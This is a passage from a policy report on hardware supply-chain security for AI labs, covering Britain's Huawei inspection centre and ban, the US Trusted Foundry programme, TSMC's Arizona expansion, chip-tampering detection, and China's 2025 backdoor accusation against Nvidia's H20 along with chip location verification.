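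The *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2019* gives the most detailed public account of the centre. At the end of 2018 the centre had 38 staff, who could read Huawei's source code and test its equipment in copies of British operators' networks. They evaluated 39 products that year, and the NCSC wanted them to examine every relevant product at least once every two years. They normally reported flaws to the NCSC, the affected operators and Huawei at the same time. In 2019, however, they found a flaw of national significance and delayed giving Huawei the full details so that the British side could assess and contain it first, according to the board's *Annual Report 2020*.

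The head of the NCSC chaired the oversight board, and a Huawei executive was deputy chair. Each year the accountancy firm Ernst & Young audited whether the centre could work independently of Huawei's headquarters, and it found no major problem. The arrangement still depended on Huawei's cooperation. In the *Annual Report 2021*, the board complained that a contractual matter had restricted the NCSC's choice of products to examine, and the auditors found that hardware had arrived late for six of the year's nine requests.

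### Matching source code to shipped products

Operators run binaries, the machine-readable programs that software tools build from source code. Reading the source code, as the inspectors did, is of little use if the shipped binary was built from something else. The centre therefore tried to build products from source in Banbury and compare the results with the versions Huawei had released in China. The two could differ as long as the engineers could explain the differences, a standard called binary equivalence.

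Huawei's way of building software made the comparison very hard. Its build machines held leftovers from earlier projects, some of its tools could turn the same code into different binaries, and components with the same version number differed significantly. The centre couldn't recreate many of the build environments. One broadband product passed, but British operators couldn't install that version because it depended on other software versions they didn't have. More than eight years after the centre opened, the HCSEC Oversight Board still could not be confident that the inspectors had read the code running in British networks.

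The centre verified eight product builds in 2019, and Huawei promised binary equivalence for every official release sold to British carriers from December 2020. The NCSC doubted that this improvement would last, because each match still took a special project rather than resulting from Huawei's normal process. The inspectors also had to repeat work because Britain's four mobile operators ran five different versions of Huawei's 5G base station in 2019.

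Comparing the finished product with the inspected source can reveal code that somebody added in between, but the board pointed out that a match provides no assurance about quality or security. If an attacker changes the source itself and the inspectors overlook the change, the two versions will still match. The number that intruders put in Juniper's firewalls could have passed such a test.

### What the inspectors could certify

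In its *2016 Annual Report*, the oversight board advised that the risks to national security had been sufficiently mitigated. By 2018 it could offer "only limited assurance" because inspectors had found shortcomings in Huawei's engineering, according to ITPro's *UK gov: Huawei hardware could pose national security risk*.

One version of Huawei's software for a 4G base station contained 70 full copies of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, in four different releases. A later version had only six full copies, but it still appeared to contain code with ten publicly known flaws, some dating back to 2006. Huawei's own rules required programmers to use safer versions of certain functions, but in places somebody had redefined the safe function so that it called the unsafe one. The HCSEC Oversight Board suspected that some developers were hiding bad practice instead of fixing it.

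Huawei accepted the criticism and promised to spend $2 billion over five years to improve its engineering. The HCSEC Oversight Board called this a proposed budget for "as yet unspecified activities". Huawei repaired particular faults. A very large number of circuit boards in British networks ran an outdated operating system, and by the end of 2020 Huawei and the operators had updated or replaced 52% of them. Another 23% had reached the end of their supported life. But the Oversight Board found no overall improvement in quality that year, and in 2019 one of Huawei's repairs had introduced a major new problem.

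The inspectors reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues in 2018 and significantly more in 2019. The NCSC did not believe that Chinese state interference had caused the defects, and it knew of no one having exploited the 2019 vulnerabilities in Britain. The findings are good evidence of poor engineering. They are weak evidence that nobody had planted a flaw, because an inspector would struggle to tell a planted flaw from an accidental one, as with Crypto AG's machines, and here there were hundreds to check. A spy with access to Huawei's products also might not have needed to plant a flaw, given how many already existed.

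The centre could therefore confirm that a particular build matched its source, that Huawei had fixed a known flaw, or that a product fell below normal standards. The NCSC said it could offer limited assurance only because the centre's work had made the defects "fairly well understood", so operators knew what to guard against. The centre could not confirm that a product contained no backdoor, and because Huawei's teams worked so inconsistently, it could infer little about one product or version from its findings about another.

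An AI lab would find Britain's approach hard to copy. Britain needed about 40 cleared specialists to examine one supplier that had agreed to hand over its source code, whereas an AI server contains firmware from many suppliers. A lab can more realistically require its suppliers to make their software reproducible, so that the lab or an outside auditor can check that the delivered version matches the source code. Huawei's difficulties suggest that a supplier has to build reproducibility into its normal process from the start.

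### How American sanctions changed the British judgement

In May 2019 the US government put Huawei on its Entity List, which restricts a company's access to American technology. Huawei had stockpiled parts and could replace many American components with chips it designed itself. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) thought the resulting changes were manageable, and in January 2020 it published guidance that allowed operators to keep using Huawei's equipment within limits (NCSC 2020).

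The United States closed that route in May 2020. Its new rule covered chips that factories anywhere made to Huawei's designs using American tools or software, which meant practically all of them. In its analysis that summer, the NCSC identified two problems for inspection, the first of which was legal. The Banbury centre was part of Huawei's British subsidiary, which was also on the list, so Huawei might no longer be allowed to send the centre affected products or designs. Huawei and the NCSC got around this in November 2020 by moving the centre into a separate company.

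Huawei would have to redesign its products around other companies' chips, which the NCSC considered risky given Huawei's record, or find a way to make chips without American technology, which the NCSC called a "truly Herculean task" that would normally take decades. Either way, the inspectors would face unfamiliar products, possibly made with tools that no outsider had tested, and could not realistically expand fast enough to inspect them. In July 2020 the NCSC advised operators not to use Huawei's redesigned 5G equipment, and the government announced that operators must remove all Huawei equipment from their 5G networks by the end of 2027.

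Huawei replied that its future in Britain had become politicised and that the decision was "about US trade policy and not security", according to Telecoms Tech News. The timing partly supports this, since Britain had been willing to keep Huawei six months earlier and inspectors had not found a backdoor in the meantime. But Huawei did not mention that the oversight board had been reporting only limited assurance since 2018, and sanctions that force a company to change its chips do affect security.

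According to a trade press article, *The NCSC advice over Huawei is convoluted but ultimately makes sense*, the reversal implied that the earlier position had "flimsy foundations". At the least, the position relied on Huawei keeping its chip supply, which Britain didn't control. A lab that relies on inspecting its suppliers runs the same risk, because earlier inspections may no longer apply if a supplier loses access to a part and has to replace it quickly.

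The NCSC also concluded that quickly removing all Huawei equipment from every network would be far riskier than keeping it. Replacing the equipment would have left operators little capacity to improve their defences against other attacks, which the NCSC considered the greater threat. The NCSC let Huawei keep supplying fibre equipment for a transitional period because Nokia was the only other established supplier.

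### Britain's deadlines and the missing compliance record

In October 2022 the government gave the policy legal force by sending orders to 35 telecom operators (UK government, *Huawei legal notices issued*, 2022). The order, *Designated Vendor Direction under section 105Z1 of the Communications Act 2003*, sets these main deadlines.

| Deadline | Limit on Huawei equipment |
|---|---|
| July 31, 2023 | At most 35% of each 5G access network |
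| October 31, 2023 | At most 35% of fibre and other gigabit access networks |
| December 31, 2023 | None in core network functions |
| December 31, 2025 | None in high-capacity transmission within core networks and between operators |
| December 31, 2027 | None in 5G networks |

BT, the largest British operator, missed the deadline to remove Huawei equipment from its core network, even though the government had already extended it from January 2023, according to ISPreview's *BT miss deadline to remove all Huawei kit from UK core network* (2024). Operators that did not comply risked fines of up to 10% of annual revenue or £100,000 a day. ITPro's *BT misses key Huawei kit removal deadline* reports that BT said it was still on track to meet the 2027 deadline.

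It is unclear whether the operators have met the later deadline. In March 2026 somebody asked Ofcom, the telecom regulator, for a list of breaches by the four big mobile companies. Ofcom replied a month later that it held no such list (*Freedom of Information request*, 2026). It collects information on the operators' progress and reports to the minister, whose department would know about any breaches. The government has also closed the Huawei oversight committee and replaced it with "stronger departmental governance arrangements", according to TelcoTitans' *UK government shutters Huawei oversight committee despite continued presence*. The committee's annual reports had been the best public evidence on Huawei's equipment. Some of that equipment remains in use, but outsiders now have no comparable source of information about it.

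PoliticsHome reports estimates of up to £2 billion for the cost of the British ban. Ministers defended the long timetable in Parliament, arguing that removing Huawei equipment faster would cost more and be more likely to disrupt mobile service. In Canada, *Bell, Telus unclear on timeline for removing Huawei equipment* (Legree, 2026) reported on December 3, 2026, that two of the country's largest operators would not commit to the government's original removal deadline.

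### The American ban and its funding gap

The United States never set up an equivalent of the Banbury centre. In 2019 the FCC barred carriers from spending its subsidies on equipment from companies that threatened national security, and in 2020 it formally designated Huawei and ZTE, another Chinese manufacturer, as such threats. The ban affected small rural carriers most, because many of them relied on the subsidies and had chosen Huawei for its low prices.

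The Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Act, which became law in March 2020, required the FCC to keep a public list, known as the Covered List, of equipment it considers a security risk. The act also created a programme to reimburse smaller carriers for removing and replacing Huawei and ZTE equipment. Congress provided $1.9 billion, but the FCC judged that the carriers' reasonable costs came to $4.98 billion. The FCC could therefore pay only about 40 cents of each dollar, and many carriers asked for more time. In December 2024 Congress let the FCC borrow the missing $3.08 billion and repay it from an auction of radio frequencies.

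The shortfall was a security problem as well as a financial one. For four years the government officially regarded the equipment as dangerous, but many carriers couldn't afford to replace it and the country had no inspection centre to tell them which flaws to worry about.

The FCC has since widened its rules. In 2022 it stopped approving new models of Huawei and ZTE telecom equipment, which effectively keeps those models off the American market. In October 2025 it voted to extend the ban to devices that contain certain parts from listed companies. In March 2026 it extended the ban again to new models of foreign-made consumer routers, whatever the company or country, and the inverter restriction that July worked the same way. The router and inverter rules treat the place of production as the risk, which is closer to the national control that Harris and Harris describe.

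### Whether the rules reach AI data centres

The British order covers only public communications networks, so it applies to the carrier that connects a lab's own data centre to others but not to the switches inside it. The order also exempts purely passive equipment, which plays no part in routing or processing data.

The American replacement programme is likewise for carriers, but the FCC's approval rules apply to a product model regardless of who buys it, so they probably keep new Huawei switches out of a lab's data centre too. The router rule covers household devices, not the large switches that connect accelerators. None of these measures requires a lab to check the equipment it already has.

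In January 2026 the European Commission proposed a revised Cybersecurity Act that would let the EU designate high-risk suppliers and restrict their products in 18 critical sectors. The EU has relied on recommendations since 2020, which member countries have followed unevenly. Under the proposal, mobile operators would have 36 months to remove high-risk suppliers' equipment from key parts of their networks. The sectors include cloud and data-centre services, so the restrictions could reach companies that rent computing to AI labs. But existing EU cybersecurity law doesn't count a company's in-house data centre as a data-centre service. If the new act keeps that definition, a lab with an in-house data centre might escape restrictions that apply to cloud providers.

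### What a ban changes

Critics of bans argue that banning one supplier moves the risk to others. Salt Typhoon, for example, got into operators through American companies' products. The NCSC warned that its advice on Huawei would leave national mobile networks with only two main suppliers, Ericsson and Nokia. A serious flaw at either could then affect more of the country. Britain may also have known less about the replacements. *The UK's New Way on Huawei*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, noted that Britain had potentially scrutinised Huawei's technology more than any other provider's. It described managing such risks as "the only way forward" for a country that depends on global supply chains.

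These are good arguments against expecting a ban to make a network secure, but even if a supplier's products are clean, a ban removes the risk that the supplier will later be told to tamper with them, which inspection can't do. In its order, the British government argued that Chinese law can require companies to act against Britain's interests, and that Huawei's employees could receive such instructions without the company's knowledge. An inspector who finds nothing wrong can't rule out a later instruction of this kind, and network equipment needs updates for as long as it is in service.

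A lab therefore has the strongest case for excluding a supplier when a hostile state can command that supplier and the supplier keeps access to the equipment after delivery, through updates or remote maintenance. The lab can exclude it without making the product itself if another company makes an adequate one. It then has to check the replacement as carefully as it would have checked the original.

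## Depending on someone else's foundry: the US Trusted Foundry programme and TSMC

Britain could order operators to remove Huawei's equipment because other companies made adequate replacements, but buyers of the most advanced chips often have no second supplier. The Pentagon faced this problem in the early 2000s and paid an American company to make its most sensitive chips in the United States under military security rules. The programme still runs, and its troubles are relevant to AI labs, which now depend on TSMC in a similar way.

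### IBM as the Pentagon's trusted foundry

By the early 2000s, chip manufacturing was moving to Asia. Defence officials feared that adversaries could tamper with chips or copy secret designs in foreign factories. *Trusted Defense Microelectronics* (Mak, 2015), testimony from Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office, describes the American response. In 2004 the Defense Department and the NSA started the Trusted Foundry Program. An NSA office managed a contract with IBM, then the only American company that could make the advanced chips the military and the intelligence agencies needed.

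The contract also solved a commercial problem. Foundries arrange their business around phone makers, which order in huge volumes and soon move on to the next model. Weapons programmes order few chips, often to designs nobody else wants, and may need the same chip for decades.

In 2006 the Pentagon opened the programme to companies that made older types of chip. One of its agencies, the Defense Microelectronics Activity (DMEA), accredits firms at every stage from design to packaging and testing. Their buildings and staff need security clearances. According to DMEA's *Trusted Supplier Program*, they must also keep an unbroken chain of custody, guard against interruptions in supply, prevent deliberate or accidental changes to the chips, and protect them from reverse engineering. The military must use accredited suppliers for chips custom-made for its own systems, but not for ordinary commercial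 chips.

DMEA defines trust as confidence that comes from assessing "the integrity of the people and processes" behind a chip. Accreditation therefore applies to the supplier, and the individual chip may not have been examined.

By August 2014 the programme had 64 accredited suppliers, 16 of which could manufacture chips. Only IBM offered what the Pentagon called leading-edge technology, a label that also covered older generations. Chipmakers name their processes in nanometres (nm), with smaller numbers for newer generations. Mak's office counted anything at 90 nm or below as leading-edge, while a Navy engineer told Congress in 2015 that the state of the art was 10 nm.

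### The sale to GlobalFoundries

In October 2014 IBM announced that it would transfer its chip plants to GlobalFoundries, a company based in the United States with owners in Abu Dhabi. IBM paid GlobalFoundries $1.5 billion to take the business, and the deal closed in July 2015. Andre Gudger, the Pentagon official responsible for industrial policy, told a House hearing that IBM had expected to lose $750 million a year by keeping it (House Armed Services Committee's *Assessing DOD's Assured Access to Microelectronics* (2015)).

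Members of Congress were surprised to learn how little the contract bound IBM. An earlier ten-year contract had expired in 2013, according to the Potomac Institute, a research organisation near Washington. The new one ran for one year, with annual renewal options until 2023. Pentagon officials said IBM had been the only bidder and had not been willing to commit for longer. A stricter contract might not have changed much. Gudger said the government had no legal power to keep a company in a business that was losing money. The Pentagon also had little commercial leverage, since it bought less than 1% of the world's chips.

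The Pentagon had no alternative to IBM's plants in the short term, and it estimated that losing access to them would cost it more than $1 billion. Defence contractors told Mak's office that moving to another foundry would take years of redesign, if a suitable foundry existed at all. IDA, a research institute that works for the Pentagon, found that no American manufacturer, including Intel, was trying to enter the leading-edge market that IBM was leaving.

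Mak blamed the Pentagon's strategy, which had addressed malicious additions to chips and leaks of secret designs but not reliance on a single supplier. In 2005, an advisory board had called for urgent action on the chip supply, but the Pentagon started assessing alternatives only after IBM's announcement.

At the hearing, Gudger expected access to continue for the next few years, while Mak doubted that it was secure for even one. Gudger was right. The plants stayed in the United States with many of the same staff, and GlobalFoundries kept making the chips. In September 2023, GlobalFoundries (2023) announced a new ten-year Pentagon contract with a spending ceiling of $3.1 billion, although the first award under it was $17.3 million. Keeping the plants and their engineers in place mattered more for continuity of supply than the change to a foreign owner.

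But the Pentagon's supplier was falling behind. *U.S. Paves Roads to Trusted Fabs* (Merritt, 2017) reported that the government's one trusted fab (a chip factory) could make nothing more advanced than 32 nm. GlobalFoundries stopped developing a 7 nm process in 2018. *GlobalFoundries becomes DoD trusted supplier* (Electronics360, 2023) reports that the accreditation of its plant in Malta, New York, covered a 12 nm process. By then, TSMC was already making 3 nm chips in volume. Many weapons work well with older chips, but a frontier lab in the same position would have a safe supply of hardware that its competitors had stopped using years before.

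### Checking chips from outside factories

The Pentagon could never have bought everything from IBM. Brett Hamilton, the Navy's chief engineer for trusted microelectronics, said at the hearing that the Navy bought racks of commercial circuit boards. The military also relied on FPGAs, chips that users can reprogramme after manufacture, and the two main American designers had all of theirs made abroad. Designing a custom chip for a 10 nm process cost about $300 million, which few weapons programmes could afford, so commercial chips grew more attractive.

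Officials therefore wanted ways to use factories they did not control. Kristen Baldwin, who oversaw systems engineering at the Pentagon, listed several at the hearing. Laboratories could examine the chips, and engineers could design a weapon so that a bad chip could not disable its critical functions, or split a chip's manufacture among several sites. Researchers were working on tiny sensors that would identify a chip and record whether anyone had interfered with it. Hamilton wanted the government to demand design files whenever it ordered a chip, because an inspector who knows what the chip should contain can check it faster and more cheaply.

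But Hamilton did not think inspection could replace careful buying. The military used hundreds of thousands of chips, and he warned that "we can't really test our way out of this problem." The laboratories had to limit testing to the parts where tampering seemed most likely or would do the most damage.

According to Merritt, the Pentagon hoped in 2017 that such methods would make several leading-edge fabs available by 2019. The change has been slower and less complete. In 2024 the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, described the Trusted Foundry programme as still operating alongside a newer approach called quantifiable assurance, which relies on evidence about the chip and how it was made. They found that a comprehensive approach was lacking. They also concluded that neither the Pentagon nor its contractors could maintain a state-of-the-art plant, because such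 plants are so expensive and the military needs so few chips of each type. If the Pentagon can't justify a private foundry, a lab would need a very unusual reason to build one for security alone.

### TSMC and the risk of a blockade

TSMC makes nearly all leading AI chips and, by a common estimate, about 90% of the most advanced chips of every kind. The exact share depends on which processes count as advanced, since Samsung and Intel also run modern plants. It hardly matters to an AI lab, because the lab can't move a chip designed for TSMC's process to another foundry without redoing much of the physical layout and testing the result. The Pentagon's contractors would have had to do the same after IBM's exit.

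China claims Taiwan as its territory and has not ruled out taking it by force. A war could destroy TSMC's plants there or drive away the engineers who run them. A blockade might stop production without damaging the plants, because Taiwan imports nearly all its fuel. Chips are light enough to fly out, but aircraft can't bring in enough fuel to keep an industrial economy running.

Either event would affect every TSMC customer at once, so a lab would not necessarily fall behind its American competitors. China has its own foundries, which is one reason governments worry about a blockade more than individual labs do. A lab could prepare by buying chips early, but stockpiling many of them would be wasteful because idle chips lose value as better ones come out.

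### What has moved to Arizona

The main American answer is to have TSMC build in the United States. TSMC announced its first plant in Phoenix, Arizona, in 2020. MacRumors' *Apple's Chip Partner TSMC to Begin Mass Production of 5nm Chips* (2021) reported a plan for a $12 billion factory that would start mass production in the first quarter of 2024. High-volume production began in the fourth quarter of 2024, on a newer process than TSMC had planned. TSMC said the proportion of usable chips was comparable to that of its Taiwanese fabs. An experienced manufacturer with government support needed more than four years to get from announcement to volume production.

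*TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (GeekRadar, 2026) and *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (Chen, 2026) describe progress on TSMC's later Arizona fabs. TSMC had started preparing the site of a fourth fab by July 2026.

| Plant in Arizona | Progress by December 2026 | Volume production |
|---|---|---|
| First fab (4 nm) | In operation | Since late 2024 |
| Second fab (3 nm) | Building finished in 2025, equipment due from late 2026 | Second half of 2027 |
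| Third fab (2 nm and newer) | Equipment due in September 2027 | By the end of the decade |
| Fifth fab | Construction began on December 4, 2026 | No date announced |
| TSMC's first packaging plant | Early construction | No date announced |

The cost has grown along with the plan. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Trump Administration Secures an Additional $100 Billion U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Investment* (2026) puts TSMC's planned total at $265 billion for 12 fabs and packaging plants. President Trump said $365 billion at the December ceremony, but TSMC told reporters that the figure was still $265 billion. That total averages about $22 billion per plant, close to the average for the first three fabs, which TSMC puts at $65 billion combined. NIST, the government body that runs the subsidy programme, lists a grant of $6.6 billion towards those three, about a tenth of their cost.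 According to GAO, the whole CHIPS Act of 2022 appropriated $39 billion for chip factories, less than the cost of two such plants.

TSMC's Arizona fabs are also technically behind its Taiwanese ones. *Analyzing TSMC's fab expansion roadmap* (Shilov, 2026) described TSMC increasing 2 nm production at several Taiwanese fabs while still building or equipping its later Arizona fabs. The first Arizona fab can make Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which use a 4 nm process, and Nvidia says it does so in volume. Nvidia's newer Rubin chips need a 3 nm process, so Arizona can't make them in volume until the second fab opens. City of Phoenix's *TSMC announces additional 100 billion investment in Arizona* says that Arizona will have about 30% of TSMC's capacity at 2 nm and more advanced processes once the announced fabs are complete, which is years away. Most of the remaining capacity would be in Taiwan.

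Packaging is a more immediate weakness. In July 2026, TSMC's Arizona fab produced some of the first American-made GPUs for Nvidia's GB300 systems, but the chips were then flown to Taiwan for packaging (Saleem, 2026, *NVIDIA's First Made-In-America GB300 GPUs Roll Off TSMC's Arizona-Based Fab 21*). *Nvidia and Intel tout homegrown American chip supply chain prowess* (James, 2026) reported that every Blackwell chip made in Arizona went to Taiwan for packaging, and that nobody manufactured high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory these chips use, in the United States.

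The slowest production step limits the number of finished accelerators. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Arizona could make processors for a million accelerators a year, but American packaging plants could finish only 200,000. During a blockade the country would get 200,000, and a second fab would not increase that number. If the country had no suitable packaging plants, as in July 2026, the number would be close to zero, however many wafers Arizona produced. Some simpler products would avoid this limit. I-Connect007, an electronics trade publication, points out that Nvidia's RTX Pro 6000 workstation GPU does not need TSMC's advanced packaging and could be made entirely in the United States, although frontier labs don't normally train their largest models on workstation cards.

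Companies are now spending heavily to close this gap. The American packaging firm Amkor is building a campus in Arizona, and Evertiq's *Amkor expands Arizona campus to $12 billion investment* (2026) reports that an expansion will almost triple its planned cleanroom space, to about 93,000 square metres. In October 2025, I-Connect007 expected the plant to start operating in 2027 or 2028. TSMC signed a ten-year agreement with Amkor in June 2026 to expand packaging and testing in the United States (Focus Taiwan's *TSMC, Amkor sign 10-year deal to boost advanced chip packaging in U.S* (2026)). A month later, Nvidia agreed to pay Amkor $1.5 billion in advance for more capacity there (Stanciuc's *Nvidia commits $1.5B to Amkor to expand US chip packaging* (2026)).

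Nvidia's prepayment is about 7% of the average cost of one of TSMC's Arizona plants. It helps create the capacity Nvidia needs and leaves Amkor to run the factory. A large lab could make a similar deal, probably together with its chip designer. Given the Pentagon's experience with IBM, the lab should ask for early notice of any sale or closure and the right to place a large final order.

### Intel as a second source

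Intel is the obvious American alternative to TSMC, because it has advanced plants in the United States and now wants to manufacture for other companies. In September 2024 the US government awarded it up to $3 billion for a programme called Secure Enclave, under which Intel is to make leading-edge chips for the military and other agencies, much as IBM once did.

In August 2025 the government also took a stake of about 10% in Intel for $8.9 billion, using subsidies it had promised the company but not yet paid, and the Secure Enclave money. The stake came without a board seat, so the government gained little say in how Intel runs its factories and no special right to inspect the chips.

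One term of the deal makes a sale like IBM's less likely. If Intel stops owning at least 51% of its foundry business within five years, the government can buy another 5% of Intel at a fixed price of $20 a share. That would dilute the other shareholders, which gives Intel a reason not to sell. But Intel still needs large commercial customers to make the foundry profitable. The division lost more than $13 billion in 2024, far more than the losses that drove IBM out, and a shareholder with 10% can't prevent Intel from closing plants it can't afford.

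Intel would be most useful to AI labs as a second source that already works before a crisis. A lab or chip designer that waited for a blockade would have to adapt its design to Intel's process while everyone else was trying to do the same.

### Tampering during manufacture

A foundry's customer tests whether the finished chips work as intended, but ordinary tests are poor at revealing extra functions. At the 2015 hearing, Representative Jackie Speier said that a hidden switch to disable a chip might need only about 1,000 transistors. Hamilton compared this with the 20 billion transistors in the largest commercial chip of the day. Nvidia's Blackwell GPU has 208 billion.

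Academic researchers have repeatedly shown that malicious changes to a chip are possible and that some are very hard to find. Hamilton called the growing number of publications on the subject alarming. He added that an attacker would need detailed knowledge of the design to build in a precise hidden function, but much less to cause random failures.

Research on detection is more encouraging. In 2023, a team from Ruhr University Bochum and the Max Planck Institute for Security and Privacy photographed the insides of four chips with an electron microscope and compared the images with the design files. To imitate tampering, the researchers had introduced 40 differences between the chips and the files, and they found 37. The three they missed were all in the most modern chip, which was made on a 28 nm process. AI accelerators have much finer features, so the same inspection would be harder and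 might miss more.

The method destroys the chip, so an inspector can examine only samples. Sampling works fairly well for detecting a change to the masks, the patterned plates a foundry uses to print circuits, because every chip printed with an altered mask carries the change. It works badly when an attacker alters only a few chips. The inspector also needs the design file, which Nvidia has for its own GPUs but an AI lab that buys them does not. The lab would have to persuade Nvidia to inspect the chips or let an independent laboratory do it.

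Nobody has publicly confirmed a case in which a foundry, or someone working at one, added a malicious circuit to a commercial chip. The best-known candidate is from 2012, when researchers at the University of Cambridge and a London firm reported a backdoor in an FPGA that the military also used. The manufacturer, Microsemi, denied this and said that the chip had an internal test function, which it disabled before shipping. The researchers themselves attributed the feature to the chip's designers, so the case is not evidence of tampering at a foundry. Counterfeits, by contrast, are a proven problem. Hamilton brought a chip from a counterfeiting investigation to the hearing and said that his laboratories were seeing unauthorised copies of very poor quality.

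The lack of a confirmed case of tampering is only modestly reassuring. TSMC itself has a strong reason to prevent tampering, since a single proven case could drive away customers around the world. The greater danger is the one Harris and Harris fear, an employee who secretly works for a state.

### Why location helps more with supply

If Taiwan were under blockade, a factory in Arizona could keep producing chips for as long as it had materials and spare parts. Customers would know it was working because chips would arrive, but they could infer much less about the chips' integrity from the factory's location. The Arizona fabs use processes that TSMC developed in Taiwan, and MacRumors reported that the company sent the first engineers it hired for Phoenix to Taiwan for training. If someone corrupted a design before it reached the foundry, plants in Arizona and Taiwan would manufacture the same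 flaw. A foreign intelligence service could also bribe or threaten employees at an American factory.

Defence officials and manufacturers see more value in domestic production than this. Slides from a 2022 conference of the NDIA, an American defence industry association, list tampering, cyberattacks and counterfeiting among the risks that buyers reduce by choosing accredited suppliers. In *From Fab to the Field*, GlobalFoundries promises "uncompromised integrity and confidentiality" from its accredited plants in New York and Vermont. The company has a commercial interest in saying so, but there are other reasons to think domestic production is safer. The US government can vet workers at an American plant, inspect it without notice and prosecute anyone who tampers with a chip, but it can do little of this in Taiwan. A foreign government would also find it harder to give orders to a plant in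 the US, and a short, guarded delivery route leaves fewer chances to intercept the chips.

These advantages are probably worth the extra cost for a chip that goes into a nuclear weapon. But most of them come from the security clearances, guarded custody and inspections that accreditation requires, so building an ordinary commercial plant in Arizona doesn't provide them. No one knows how much accreditation reduces tampering, because there are no confirmed cases at accredited or ordinary plants.

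The domestic chain of custody for AI chips was also incomplete in 2026. A Blackwell processor made in Phoenix went to Taiwan to be packaged with another company's memory, then to a server factory. More of that route can stay in the United States once Amkor's and TSMC's packaging plants open there. Until then, a lab worried about tampering would gain more from having its chip designer inspect samples after packaging than from insisting on processors made in Arizona.

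## Depending on a rival's chips: China and Nvidia

American labs worry that a war could cut them off from Taiwan's factories. Chinese labs have already lost legal access to the best chips made there, because the US government forbids Nvidia to sell them to China. Nvidia could still offer weaker chips, but in 2025 China's government warned that these might contain a backdoor, a hidden way for an outsider to get in. China is now trying to replace the whole chain with domestic suppliers, the largest attempt by any state to own its AI hardware.

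### The summons over the H20

Nvidia designed the H20 chip for Chinese customers after the United States tightened its export limits in late 2023. The US government blocked H20 sales in April 2025 and allowed them again in July. On July 31 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain the chip's "backdoor safety risks" and hand over supporting material, as Fortune (2025) reported.

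According to a translation in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025), the regulator cited as evidence American lawmakers' calls for tracking features in exported chips. It also said unnamed American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely was already mature. The statement identified no circuit, firmware function or incident. Paul Triolo, a China technology specialist at the advisory firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, was "skeptical" because of this lack of detail, according to a press quotation that a reader posted under Schneier's *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (2025).

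State media kept up the pressure on Nvidia, with People's Daily demanding "convincing security proofs," according to The Sun Malaysia. Such proof is hard to provide. British inspectors had access to Huawei's source code for ten years and still couldn't certify that its telecom equipment contained no backdoor. Chinese engineers could take an H20 apart, but without Nvidia's design files they would have little to compare it with.

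The summons itself was not a penalty, and Geopolitechs put the likely maximum fine at 500,000 yuan, or about $70,000. A formal cybersecurity review would have been far more serious. In 2023 the American memory maker Micron failed one within two months, and some operators of critical infrastructure then had to remove its products. Private companies under no such obligation also became wary of Micron.

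### Nvidia's case against kill switches

Nvidia replied the same evening that its chips had no backdoors and gave nobody a way to access or control them remotely. It then published a broader argument, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, aimed as much at Washington as at Beijing. Some American commentators and policymakers wanted chips to have kill switches, which could remotely disable a GPU without its user's knowledge or consent.

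Nvidia's main objection is that a kill switch creates a single point of failure, because anyone who gains control of it can disable the hardware that hospitals, air-traffic systems and data centres rely on. The company cites the Clipper Chip, an encryption chip promoted by the NSA in 1993 that gave the government a way to read encrypted traffic. Researchers found serious flaws in the chip, and the government's access destroyed users' confidence in it. Nvidia also rejects the comparison with a phone's remote-wipe function, because the phone's owner chooses to use that software, while a chip's owner could never remove a switch built into its circuits.

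This is a good argument against building kill switches, but it doesn't prove that the H20 lacks one. Nvidia had billions of dollars in sales at stake and would have denied the charge whether or not it was true. A better reason to believe the denial is that Nvidia, like TSMC, could lose customers worldwide over a single proven case.

The American experts the regulator mentioned may only have been discussing proposals. In *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, for example, Petrie (2025) proposes off-switches for future chips and insists that nobody should be able to use them to block legitimate work. Such research makes a future switch more plausible, but it isn't evidence that Nvidia put one in a chip it was already selling.

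### How location verification works

The regulator's other point had a firmer basis. Senator Tom Cotton introduced a bill in May 2025 to require location verification in export-controlled AI chips, according to Deutsche Welle's *网信办约谈后 英伟达：芯片没有“后门”漏洞*. In its AI Action Plan, published about a week before the summons, the White House also told officials to explore such features with industry.

The purpose is to catch smuggling, which is a real problem. On December 3, 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman (2026), in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). Senators also questioned him about Nvidia's sales to Megaspeed, a Singapore company (Hendrix (2026), in *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking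 Committee*).

One way to verify a chip's location is to measure how long it takes to answer a server at a known place. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If the answer arrives one millisecond after the question, the signal has covered at most 200 kilometres there and back, so the chip is no more than 100 kilometres away. Real networks add delays, so the estimate is less precise. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, puts the accuracy at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That would be enough to tell whether a chip is in Malaysia or China, but not which building it is in.

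### What Nvidia has shipped

Nvidia has moved much closer to tracking its chips since the summons. In December 2025 it announced optional software for monitoring large groups of GPUs. TechInformed, citing Reuters, described a feature that could use a chip's communication delays to estimate which country it was in.

The product, Fleet Intelligence, is now generally available. Customers install a program that sends data on their GPUs' health and configuration to Nvidia's cloud service. Fleet Intelligence also supports attestation, in which a device sends a signed report of its hardware and the code it is running. Nvidia has published the program's source code and says the program is read-only and can't change the settings of the machine it monitors. Attestation works only on the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations. The H20 belongs to the older Hopper generation, so its owners can use the monitoring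 but not the attestation.

On November 30, 2026, Nvidia announced that cloud companies outside the United States that rent out its GPUs would have to use the software to prove each GPU's location. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* that the software already covered more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs and that the US Commerce Department uses the records in its audits. Nvidia gave no start date for the requirement.

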